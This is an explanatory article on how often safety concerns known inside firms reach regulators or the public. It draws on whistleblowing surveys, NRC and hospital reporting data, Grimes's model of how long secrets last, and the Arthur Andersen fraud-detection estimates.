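# How often internal safety concerns reach regulators or the public in high-hazard technology firms

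## What it means for a safety concern to surface

Companies that build aircraft, sell medicines, make chemicals or train advanced AI systems usually have the earliest evidence that a product is dangerous. An engineer sees a failed test, or a support team keeps getting the same complaint. Regulators and the public depend on that evidence reaching people outside the company, and some of it never does. Scholars of whistleblowing, accounting researchers, hospital inspectors and regulators have all tried to measure how much gets out, but they count different things, so comparing their percentages is of little use without a common set of terms.

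### The path of a hazard

A hazard can pass through five steps:

1. It exists.
2. Someone in the firm notices it.
3. Someone raises it inside, with a supervisor, a manager, a hotline or another internal channel. This is an internal report.
4. A regulator learns of it.
5. The public learns of it.

Each step has its own probability and delay. The steps usually happen in this order, but a crash can reveal a hazard to the regulator and the public on the same day, and a worker can call an inspector without going through managers.

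The third step often takes several tries. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) studied a British advice line's notes on 868 callers who had raised a concern at work. Of these, 484 had raised it at least twice and 142 at least three times. Of the 1,516 attempts, 80.7 percent went to someone inside the organisation, 16.6 percent to an outsider such as a regulator, and the rest to a union. Even at the third attempt, about 60 percent tried an internal channel. Vandekerckhove and Phillips note that the sample overrepresents failed reports, because people whose first report worked had little reason to call.

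The word "whistleblowing" covers both internal and external reports. Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational dissidence*, defined it as disclosure by an organisation's members to anyone who may be able to act. By that definition, a nurse who tells the ward manager and a nurse who tells a newspaper are both whistleblowers, so a count of whistleblowers doesn't show how many concerns reached regulators.

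Information reaches a regulator mainly in two ways. An employee can make an external report, which means taking the information to the regulator or to anyone else outside the firm, such as a court or a journalist. The firm can also make a company disclosure by notifying the regulator or publishing the hazard, whether or not the law requires it. Protection against dismissal affects external reports, while filing deadlines and fines for lateness affect company disclosures, so a single figure for both gives little idea of what to fix.

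Official statistics sometimes combine safety concerns raised by individuals with those reported by companies or identified by regulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. The NRC normally excludes what a plant's managers tell it in their official role, but it makes an exception for suspected wilful violations. Companies supplied 48 percent of that year's wrongdoing concerns, and NRC staff supplied some of the others without anyone at the plant having to speak up.

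A rise in external reports can also mean that workers have become afraid to raise problems with their employer. The NRC treats a large number of allegations from one site's workers as a possible sign of this. It chose two nuclear plants for closer review for that reason in 2024, and at one of them, Saint Lucie, it substantiated allegations that operations staff worked in a climate where people were afraid to raise problems.

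### One chain, several rates

The surfacing rate is the share of hazards known inside a firm that a regulator or the public learns about within a set period. Measuring it requires deciding which hazards to include, what counts as surfacing, and how long to wait.

Several different surfacing figures can be correct for the same firm, depending on which stages are compared and over what period. An invented firm has 100 hazards in its products. Employees notice 60 of them and raise 40 internally. The regulator learns of 10 of those 40, and the public learns of 4 of those 10. The probabilities of the four transitions are 60, 67, 25 and 40 percent, which multiply to 4 percent, the share of all hazards that become public. The surfacing rate is 10 out of 60, or 17 percent. An analyst who starts from internal reports instead gets 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. If the regulator heard of only 3 of the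 10 within a year of someone at the firm noticing them, the one-year surfacing rate is 3 out of 60, or 5 percent.

The disclosure delay runs from when someone in the firm first knew of a hazard to when a regulator or the public learned of it, including any delay in passing the concern up within the firm. If an engineer notices a cracked part and tells a manager a month later, and the firm notifies the regulator fourteen months after that, the disclosure delay is fifteen months. Counting from the day a committee formally found the part unsafe might give two weeks, so a firm accused of lateness has an interest in using that later date.

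The first step, reporting a concern internally, can be quick. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million internal reports in 2025 from 4,052 organisations that are NAVEX customers. NAVEX sells hotline and case-management systems, so it has a stake in their reputation. At the median organisation, the typical report came 8 days after the incident, or 5 days for environment, health and safety matters. These figures exclude incidents that nobody reported.

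Investigators have counted most of the steps between patient harm and an outside report in American hospitals, though these are not technology firms. The inspector general's office of the US health department reviewed the medical records of a national sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. It then asked the hospitals about these events and got answers on 266. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) reports that hospitals had captured 94 of them in their incident-reporting or other surveillance systems. Federal or state rules required an outside report for 15 of the 94, and hospitals had made 5 of those 15 reports. They had also voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 to states, accreditation organisations, professional groups and other bodies.

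| Denominator | Events | Reported to any outside body | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured events that the rules required hospitals to report | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| All captured events | 94 | 12 | 13% |
| All harm events on which hospitals answered | 266 | 12 | 5% |

The last row assumes that no hospital reported an event missing from its own systems, because the investigators asked about outside reports only for events those systems had captured. They also counted "don't know" as not reported, which may understate how often hospitals reported. The sample is small, so a standard 95 percent interval around 5 out of 15 runs from roughly 12 to 62 percent. The time limit was generous in this case, since hospitals answered the survey in 2023, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, and so had more than four years to report.

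Fierce Healthcare reported that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm, and that in 46 percent of the missed cases staff had not considered the event to be harm. Maxwell found that, of the seven events that hospitals should have reported to a state but did not, two had caused permanent harm and two had contributed to a death. Confusion about the rules probably explains some of the missing reports. One hospital did not report an infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the physician reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

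### Why famous scandals cannot give the rate

Judging all hazards by the ones that came to light is selection bias. Every publicly known scandal has surfaced, so the surfacing rate among such cases is 100 percent, whether firms kept back one hazard for each that came out or a thousand. A historian who studied the invented firm through press cuttings would find 4 hazards and have no way to learn about the other 56 that its employees knew of.

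The visible cases also differ from the rest in that they tend to be ones in which people died or a lawsuit forced the release of internal e-mails. Vandekerckhove and Phillips similarly point out that in whistleblower research, samples built from media reports tend to contain only high-profile cases, and people who go to court are a subset of those whose reports failed.

Known cases also give an unreliable estimate of disclosure delays. A hazard that a firm has hidden for thirty years and is still hiding has no disclosure delay to count, so the average over known cases tends to be too short. Journalists favor long cover-ups, which pushes the average up, and nobody can tell from the scandals alone which effect is larger. But scandals can show the mechanism: who knew, whom they told, and where the message stopped.

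### Counting what stayed hidden

To estimate the rate, researchers need some evidence of the hazards that did not surface in the ordinary way. They have five methods for finding them, and each misses different hazards.

- Researchers can ask employees whether they saw misconduct or a hazard, and whom they told. Surveys of this kind cover the second and third steps and part of the fourth. The answers depend on what respondents regard as a problem, and usually no one checks them.
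- A regulator can offer an amnesty, with reduced penalties for firms that hand over reports they should have filed years before, as the US Environmental Protection Agency did with chemical makers. The haul is a minimum, because a firm may still prefer to keep its worst material back.
- In a look-back, investigators search old records and count what people missed or did not report at the time. The hospital study is one. A look-back can find hazards that nobody inside had recognised, but only if they left a trace on paper.
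- Some outside event can bring a sudden rise in scrutiny to one group of firms. Researchers then compare how much misconduct comes out there with how much comes out elsewhere.
- Where internal documents become available, one can compare the date on which the firm knew with the date on which it reported. This gives the disclosure delay directly, though only for hazards that came out in the end.

The scrutiny method compares how often investigators find fraud in normal times and under sudden scrutiny. Suppose they find it at 3 in every 100 firms in normal times, and at 12 in every 100 otherwise similar firms under scrutiny. Then at least 12 in 100 were committing fraud all along, and the normal process caught at most 3 of those 12. The detection likelihood, the probability that existing misconduct is found in normal times, is therefore at most 25 percent. This is an upper bound because even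 intense scrutiny misses some cases. Dyck et al., a team of finance researchers, applied this reasoning to companies that had lost the auditor Arthur Andersen, and also describe their result as an upper bound. The method depends on the two groups of firms being similar, because if the firms under scrutiny were more prone to fraud to begin with, the calculation understates normal detection.

Detection likelihood is measured against all misconduct that exists, while surfacing rate is measured against only what someone inside the firm knows. These totals are nearly the same for deliberate fraud, since the person who commits it knows about it. They can differ greatly for design flaws, since there may be some that no one has spotted yet.

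### Resolved and unresolved concerns

A low surfacing rate is not always a failure, partly because many concerns are mistaken. Over the five years to 2024, the NRC substantiated on average about 22 percent of the concerns it received about reactors and 47 percent of those about other users of nuclear materials. Among NAVEX's customers, the median organisation substantiated 44 percent of its internal reports. Across all customers combined, the rate was 64 percent for health and safety reports and 69 percent for product quality and safety reports. The two sources are not directly comparable, because the NRC's figures are a regulator's findings, whereas NAVEX's customers investigate themselves and NAVEX excludes cases closed for lack of information. "Unsubstantiated" can also mean only that the investigator found too little proof. Still, a regulator that received every concern raised in every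 firm would spend much of its time on concerns that investigations would not substantiate.

Other concerns are real but minor, or the firm deals with them. The rules did not require hospitals to report 79 of their 94 captured events. A concern is resolved only when the firm has shown that the hazard does not exist or has removed it, whatever the paperwork may suggest. Outsiders lose little by not hearing of a resolved concern, unless other firms use the same part or process and could have learned from it.

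A closed case is weak evidence that a concern was resolved. In NAVEX's data, 22.4 percent of substantiated reports on environment, health and safety ended in "no action", compared with 13.7 percent of substantiated reports of all kinds. Some of those hazards may have been gone by the time the case closed, so the figure does not measure how many remained. The hospital investigators had enough information to determine what followed 48 captured events. Hospitals investigated 17 of them and made safety improvements after 11. When hospitals chose not to investigate, they often said the harm was a known complication or unpreventable. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the earlier failures to capture events to similarly narrow definitions of harm. Managers who would have to pay for a repair often also decide whether a concern counts as resolved,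 so a firm's own count of unresolved concerns is likely to be too low.

The surfacing rate that matters most for public safety is the rate for serious unresolved hazards, which the overall rate can hide. Suppose a firm knows of 60 hazards, of which 45 are minor or soon fixed and 15 are serious and unresolved. If the regulator learns of 10, the overall surfacing rate is 17 percent. If 9 of those 10 are serious, the regulator has learned of 60 percent of the serious hazards. If only 1 is serious, it has learned of 7 percent.

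## How many employees who see a problem report it, and to whom

Employee surveys are the broadest evidence on whether people report the problems they notice. They cover misconduct that never became public, but they rely on employees' memories, which are not checked.

### How many speak up at all

The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) draws on the non-profit's 2011 survey of private-sector employees in the US. The center asked employees whether they had observed misconduct in the past 12 months and whether they had reported it to someone who could help deal with it. Forty-five percent had observed misconduct, and 65 percent of those employees had reported it.

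The ERC also showed respondents a list of specific behaviors and asked whether they had reported each one they had seen. The reporting rate was 52 percent. The ERC thinks this is lower than the rate from the general question mainly because people often see a listed behavior without thinking of it as misconduct. It adds that people who answer the general question may have more serious incidents in mind, which they report more often. Reporting was a little more likely than average for violations of health or safety rules (59 percent) and for goods or services that failed to meet specifications (63 percent).

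The ERC's successor, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), covers more than 2,800 American employees in *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025). In 2023, 64 percent of those who had observed misconduct reported it, down from 71 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2017. Part of the fall may come from changes in the survey's wording. ECI's *The Global Business Ethics Survey*, which covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries, gives no global trend from before 2020 because ECI changed its questions about reporting in the last two rounds. The median country's reporting rate in that survey was 72 percent.

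Government employees gave similar answers. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal staff in 1992 and 2010 and got about 13,400 and 42,000 responses. In its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), 17.7 percent of respondents in 1992 and 11.1 percent in 2010 said they had personally observed, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the past 12 months. Among these observers, 40 percent in 1992 and 35 percent in 2010 said they had not reported it. The remaining 60 and 65 percent overstate reporting, because telling a relative or co-worker counted. Only a third of observers in 2010 had told their immediate supervisor.

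Safecall, a company that sells whistleblowing services, commissioned a poll of 2,008 UK workers in September 2025 that asked directly about safety. Safecall's *The Employee Voice* (2025) found that 32 percent had witnessed unsafe practices. According to HRreview's *Reporting gap leaves UK workplaces exposed to unresolved misconduct, research shows*, 23 percent of all workers had reported such practices, or 72 percent of witnesses. (HRreview gives the share of witnesses as 35 percent, but its 72 percent figure is consistent only with Safecall's 32 percent.) Workers were more likely to report unsafe practices than any other kind of misconduct in the poll. Fewer than half of those who had seen bribery reported it.

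These rates may not apply to dangerous products, because most of the problems respondents had seen were of other kinds. In the 2010 federal survey, 39 percent of observers said the most serious problem they had seen was waste from a badly managed program, and only 4.6 percent named a substantial danger to public health or safety. Safecall's question covers unsafe working conditions, where the witness may be the person at risk. An operator whose machine is missing a guard has a personal reason to complain that an engineer worried about customers lacks, so 72 percent is probably too high for product hazards.

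### Who hears about it

Most employees who report a problem tell their supervisor. In the ERC's survey, 56 percent of first reports went to the direct supervisor, 26 percent to higher management, 5 percent to a hotline and 3 percent to someone outside the company. Among later reports, 11 percent went outside the company. Counting every attempt, 83 percent of reporters told their supervisor at some point, 16 percent used a hotline and 18 percent reported outside the company.

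Of the employees who ever reported a problem outside their company, 84 percent had reported it internally first. Half of those who started outside later reported internally too. Only 2 percent of all employees who reported a problem went outside and never told their employer.

About 12 percent of all employees who see a problem ever report it outside the company, since 65 percent report it and 18 percent of those reporters go outside (0.65 × 0.18). With the 52 percent reporting rate for listed behaviors, the share is about 9 percent, if the same 18 percent of reporters go outside. "Outside" is a broad category that includes people with no power to fix the problem.

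The Merit Systems Protection Board's appendix gives a more detailed breakdown, though for government agencies instead of companies. Respondents could tick several recipients.

| Recipient outside the management chain | Share of observers, 1992 | Share of observers, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency inspector general | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Member of Congress or staff | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Law enforcement official | 2.7% | 1.5% |
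| Office of Special Counsel (handles federal whistleblowing) | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Government Accountability Office (audits for Congress) | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| News media | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Advocacy group | 0.7% | 0.6% |

An inspector general belongs to the agency but investigates it independently. The rows in the 2010 column add up to about 11 percent of observers, or about 6 percent without the inspectors general. These are upper limits on the share who told anyone on this list, because one person may appear in several rows, but they leave out unions and an "other" category that 9 percent ticked. The ERC's 12 percent therefore looks high as an estimate of how many observers report to an authority fully outside the organisation, and hardly any observers go to a journalist.

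British advice-line records show that callers went outside their organisation more often when earlier attempts to raise a concern had brought no result. *Whistleblowing*, by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, is an earlier analysis of the same callers that Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied. It found that 7 percent of first attempts went outside the organisation, compared with 23 percent of second attempts, 36 percent of third attempts and 48 percent of the 21 fourth attempts. Some callers may also have gone to a regulator afterwards without Public Concern at Work hearing of it, since the charity learned the final outcome in only 62 of its 1,000 cases.

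Employees prefer to report internally first partly out of loyalty and familiarity, and partly because internal reports require less evidence. Iwasaki (2025) points out that outside authorities require stronger proof than a compliance department does, and that employees often can't gather it in the early stages of a crime. If the same holds for technical hazards, some of the delay before outside disclosure is time employees spend gathering evidence.

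External reporting is also less common where employees trust senior management. The ERC found that 14 percent of employees who reported a problem told someone outside the company where such trust existed, compared with 30 percent where it did not. A regulator that relies on external reports will therefore tend to hear less about hazards at firms whose staff believe, rightly or wrongly, that management is dealing with them.

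Employees also say they would be more likely to report a problem externally if it were serious. When the ERC asked what would make them do so, 76 percent said they would if silence might cause harm to people, but only 18 percent of those who had reported misconduct had reported it externally. Most real misconduct endangers nobody, so external reporting may well be more common for lethal hazards than for misconduct in general. Employees may also overestimate their willingness to report.

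### Why people stay silent

In the ERC's 2005 survey, 59 percent of employees who had kept quiet about a problem said they believed no corrective action would follow if they reported it, 46 percent said they feared retaliation, and 24 percent thought someone else would report it.

In 2010, the Merit Systems Protection Board asked all its respondents which concerns would affect their decision to report. The most common concern was whether they had enough proof, at 74 percent, while 54 percent cited the belief that nothing would be done and 37 percent cited fear of suspension, demotion or firing. The Board concludes that whether the agency will act matters more than fear, but its own figures are less clear. When asked what would encourage them to report, 59 percent called protection from reprisal "very important" and 57 percent said the same of getting the problem corrected.

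Doubt about proof probably affects reporting more in a technology firm than in a government office. A clerk who sees a colleague steal knows what happened, but an engineer with two odd test results may have found a fatal defect or a faulty sensor, and often needs the firm's data and equipment to tell which.

*Speaking up in healthcare* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) reports that 71.5 percent of staff in the English health service feel safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 56.8 percent believe their organisation will act on patient safety concerns. Protecting people who speak up would not by itself close that gap.

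Safecall's claim that only 18 percent of employees expect meaningful change from a report is too pessimistic. Another 38 percent answered that the firm would investigate properly and make recommendations, and many of them presumably expect something to change. Only 26 percent answered that an investigation would probably change nothing, that the firm would ignore the report, or that nothing would happen. A further 10 percent expected retaliation. When Safecall asked about barriers to reporting, 36 percent cited fear for their career and 34 percent did not trust senior managers to take the matter seriously.

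The fear of retaliation has some basis. In ECI's 2023 American survey, 49 percent of those who reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation. The federal figure for 2010 is lower. Only 43 percent of employees who made a report became known as the source, and about 36 percent of that group said they had suffered reprisal or been threatened with it. Both figures reflect employees' perceptions, and a bad appraisal after a report may have other causes. The advice-line records show much worse treatment. A quarter of the callers who described a response to their first attempt to report said the employer had dismissed them, but those records overrepresent failed reports.

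### Whether internal reports do any good

Comparing firms that receive many internal reports with firms that receive few can partly test the belief that reporting is futile. Stubben and Welch (2020) did this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, using nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, supplied by the hotline vendor NAVEX. Companies with more internal reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts.

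*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. It compares firms one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their reporting systems, roughly the gap between a typical firm and one in the top sixth. The more active firm had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. More active use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

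Firms with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that more reports don't simply mean more problems. Stubben and Welch think managers use the reports to fix problems early. This is plausible, but a well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Active users of the reporting systems were more profitable in the 2018 version of the paper, and firms with weak corporate governance used their systems less. Managers could also use early warnings to keep a problem quiet, which would reduce lawsuits without removing the hazard. Only 8.1 percent of the reports concerned workplace safety, while 54.9 percent were about personnel matters such as harassment, so the result is weak evidence about dangerous products.

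A low number of internal reports gives a regulator little evidence that a firm is safe, because staff may have stopped using the channel.

### From observers to hazards

The 12 percent figure is a share of people. The share of hazards reported outside the firm should be higher, because several people usually know about the same hazard and only one of them needs to report it.

If each of *n* observers independently has a probability *q* of reporting a problem outside the firm, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For ten observers, this is 1 − 0.883^10, or about 71 percent, when *q* is 11.7 percent, the product of the two ERC figures before rounding. It is 63 percent when *q* is the lower estimate of 9.4 percent.

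Colleagues don't decide independently whether to report a problem, because they work for the same managers, hear the same reassurances and have the same bonus at stake. If one of them saw the last complainer lose a promotion, the rest of the team usually saw it too. If all ten would make the same choice, the probability of a report stays at 12 percent, the same as with one observer.

Suppose that in four workplaces out of five, each employee who sees a problem has a 2 percent chance of reporting it outside the company, while in the fifth, where relations have broken down, each has a 50 percent chance. The average chance is still about 12 percent.

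| People who know of the hazard | Independent, 11.7% each | Independent, 9.4% each | Clustered example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| 3 | 31% | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 71% | 63% | 35% |
| 20 | 92% | 86% | 47% |

In the clustered example, adding witnesses mostly raises the chance of an external report at the one workplace where a report was already likely. An analyst who assumed that employees decide independently whether to report would expect twice as many hazards seen by ten people to be reported externally as actually are.

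Nobody has measured how strongly colleagues' reporting decisions cluster in high-hazard firms. The ERC's split by trust in senior management allows a rough estimate of one part of the effect. If 14 percent of reporters go outside the firm in workplaces where employees trust senior management and 30 percent do where they don't, and 65 percent of observers report in both, the chance that at least one of ten observers reports outside falls only from 71 to about 68 percent. But colleagues share many other things, which may include a mistaken technical judgment or the belief that somebody else has already told the regulator. Of the federal respondents, 34 percent said that belief would affect their decision.

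Even a correct estimate of the chance that someone in a group reports a hazard externally would differ from the share of hazards that surface, because some reports go to people who can't act, some regulators don't follow up, and the firm may disclose the hazard itself. The ERC figures also mix trivial misconduct with grave hazards. The calculation is most useful as a warning against reading 12 percent as the share of hazards that get out, and against the opposite mistake of assuming that any secret known to ten people will get out.

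### How long a shared secret lasts

The physicist David Robert Grimes approached the same problem from the other end, starting from secrets that large organisations had kept for years. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come out long ago. In Grimes's model, *N* people know a secret and each has a small probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The probability that it has come out after *t* years is

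L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

When *N* × *p* is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−tNp), so doubling the number of people has about the same effect as doubling the time. To estimate *p*, Grimes took three scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People counted as knowing | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly leak rate per person |
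|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left syphilis patients untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest rate, a group must stay below about 2,500 people to keep the risk of exposure under 5 percent over five years, and below about 250 to keep it under 5 percent over fifty years.

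A comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed out that in the versions of the model where the group shrinks over time, the probability that the secret has come out eventually falls, which is impossible because a secret cannot become unexposed. Grimes accepted the point. The handling editor replied that the error did not affect the constant-group version, on which the conclusions were based. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) later used a corrected form that adds up the risk over time, but kept the 2016 leak rate and the assumption that leaks are independent.

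Other objections are harder to fix. Another commenter in nmrqip's thread argued that three cases, one with a leak rate more than 50 times higher than the other two, cannot support a general rate. The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out* notes that Grimes could only use secrets that had come out, which creates selection bias. Grimes acknowledged this in 2016 but replied that the other estimates were so cautious that the true rate was more likely to be higher than lower.

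Grimes kept his estimate of the leak rate low mainly by counting an organisation's whole staff as knowing the secret, which makes his model less suitable for hazards in firms. If only 300 of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency knew about PRISM, the leak rate per informed person would be a hundred times higher. At the FBI, where Grimes counted 500 people, 28 examiners did the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. Exposure took six years, even though one scientist, Frederic Whitehurst, had by then written several hundred letters to his superiors about the laboratory's methods.

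If twenty engineers know of a defect, Grimes's lowest rate implies a 0.08 percent chance that one of them exposes it within ten years, and the FBI rate implies about 5 percent. The survey figure implies a 92 percent chance that at least one tells someone outside the firm, if each decides independently. The surveys count any external report about any misconduct, including reports that led nowhere, while Grimes counted only exposures that ended the secret and averaged them over thousands of people who may have known nothing. These estimates are too far apart for either to be used as the rate at which hazards known to a small team surface. Grimes attributes the secrets that do last to how few people know them, and few people know about many engineering defects in their early years.

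## Hidden accounting fraud after the fall of Arthur Andersen

Surveys can estimate how many people speak up, but not how many of the problems they saw were exposed. Finance researchers have estimated, with unusual care, the share of accounting frauds that are exposed. This detection likelihood is similar in meaning to a surfacing rate, the share of problems that reach regulators or the public, although fraud is not a safety hazard.

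*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) bases the estimate on the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which exposed a large group of companies to an unplanned search for fraud.

### A sudden search of one auditor's clients

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron. In October 2001 Enron acknowledged an inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of company accounts and share trading. Within weeks the press was questioning Andersen's work for other clients. The scandal put Andersen out of business, and its clients had to find new auditors.

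The new auditors had good reason to look hard. An earlier draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) points out that a new auditor wants to reveal its predecessor's mistakes before it becomes responsible for them. Journalists were also searching the same companies for the next Enron, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other US companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Since Andersen's fall was unexpected, no company could have cleaned up its accounts in anticipation. A difference between the groups should therefore reflect how hard people looked for fraud.

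They used four measures of fraud. These are alleged frauds, because companies nearly always settle such cases before a court rules on intent. The published totals and ratios imply the following split between the groups.

| Measure | Cases at 353 former Andersen clients | Cases at 2,404 other companies | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
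| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

### From two rates to one probability

The calculation starts from an identity:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

Researchers can estimate the total number of frauds by dividing the number that come out by the likelihood of detection. They can count the frauds that come out, but they can't observe the likelihood of detection directly in normal times.

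Restatement rates can be used to estimate *d*, the normal likelihood that false accounts are detected. The estimate assumes that the share of companies with false accounts, *F*, is the same among former Andersen clients and other companies. Among the other companies, 4.87 percent had to restate, so *F* × *d* = 4.87 percent. Among former Andersen clients, the figure was 14.45 percent. If the searchers found all the false accounts there, *F* is 14.45 percent and *d* = 4.87 / 14.45, or 0.34.

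The best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 0.45. This estimate pools restatements with the frauds that auditors helped expose, because new auditors were best placed to find those. Pooling all four measures gives 0.38.

In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.39 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out in a shareholder lawsuit. By the same identity, dividing this figure by 0.332 gives the total share of large companies committing fraud, which is 10.2 percent, with an interval from 7 to 14 percent. The claim that one large company in ten commits securities fraud each year comes from this estimate.

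That division takes its numerator from shareholder lawsuits and its denominator from other measures. Using the lawsuits' own detection likelihood of 0.47 gives 7.2 percent. Dyck and colleagues prefer 0.33. Shareholder lawsuits can also follow misconduct such as price fixing, which a new auditor has little chance of noticing, so 0.47 is probably too high. But using 0.33 assumes that price fixing normally comes out as often as false accounts do, and the researchers have no direct evidence of that. The 2014 draft, which used somewhat different data and methods, estimated detection at 27 percent and the share of companies committing fraud at about one in seven.

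### Were Andersen's clients more fraudulent?

Andersen's criminal conviction seems to be weak evidence against the assumption that the two groups were equally fraudulent, because it was for obstruction of justice and a higher court unanimously overturned it.

Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies over 1998 to 2000, before the scandal. Frauds that auditors helped expose had affected 1.9 percent of Andersen's clients and 2.0 percent of the others. Andersen's clients also scored slightly better on a standard formula for detecting signs of manipulation in published accounts. But restatements were more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4 percent compared with 13.7 percent for the rest. That gap could easily be due to chance, but it matters because restatements make up 168 of the 189 cases behind the best estimate. If the gap was real, the detection likelihood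 for restatements would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40.

The two groups also differed by industry. Utilities made up 21 percent of Andersen's clients and 10 percent of other companies, while Andersen had fewer banks and computer companies. When the researchers left out one industry, region or large state at a time, the restatement figure stayed between 0.30 and 0.40. The figure for frauds that auditors helped expose was much less stable, doubling to 0.59 when they left out communications and transport companies, which apparently accounted for four of the seven Andersen cases.

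A further test covered 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded. Former Andersen clients were then about as likely as other companies to restate their accounts or face SEC enforcement, which is evidence against the idea that they were in businesses naturally prone to fraud. They still faced more shareholder lawsuits, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), an earlier paper by the same researchers, cites research documenting that Andersen's auditing had deteriorated before Enron. A lax auditor would leave its clients with more undiscovered fraud even if they committed no more of it than other companies. In that case, the normal detection likelihood would be higher than 0.33.

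### Why one-third is probably too high

If Andersen's clients were like other companies, 0.33 is still an upper bound, because the search could have missed some fraud. One known weakness is that, by an estimate Dyck and colleagues cite, a quarter of the former clients kept their old audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If the search found only 80 percent of the fraud at former Andersen clients, the normal detection likelihood would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26.

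After the frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, auditors and the SEC may have looked harder at every company, including the comparison group that had never used Andersen. This would have raised the number of frauds found in that group, which would also make normal detection look better than it was.

Milder misconduct seems to be discovered less often. Dyck and colleagues cite a model by Zakolyukina in which 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6 percent of the manipulation is discovered.

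Company records also suggest that much misconduct does not become public. *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) examines confidential files from large multinational firms. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* gives the figures for three of them, which averaged about 96,000 employees. In 2017 the firms substantiated an average of 128 violations each, including 18 cases of bribery and 16 of fraud in accounting or financial reporting. The broadest public database of regulatory violations had an average of two entries per firm for that year.

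Dividing the two counts (2 out of 128, or 1.6 percent) doesn't give a surfacing rate, because they may not cover the same incidents and a firm may have told a regulator about a violation that never led to a penalty. Many of the 128 may also have been small matters that the firm fixed.

In the 2014 draft, the frauds that were exposed had lasted an average of 590 days, or about twenty months, based on the dates in the shareholder lawsuits. The true average may be longer, since for most of the period the law barred claims over violations more than three years old. Managers have a financial reason to keep a fraud hidden. Dyck and colleagues estimate that a company loses 25 percent of its share value when a fraud is exposed and 11 percent when it stays hidden.

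### Who exposes fraud

The 2009 study covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Dyck and colleagues searched the news coverage of each case, about 800 articles on average, to find who started the exposure. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. They credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with starting the exposure of Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it.

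The companies' own boards or managers revealed 64 of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees and outsiders exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Media | 20 | 13% |
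| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

When the researchers weighted cases by the size of the fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 percent. Journalists gain most from exposing a large fraud at a well-known company.

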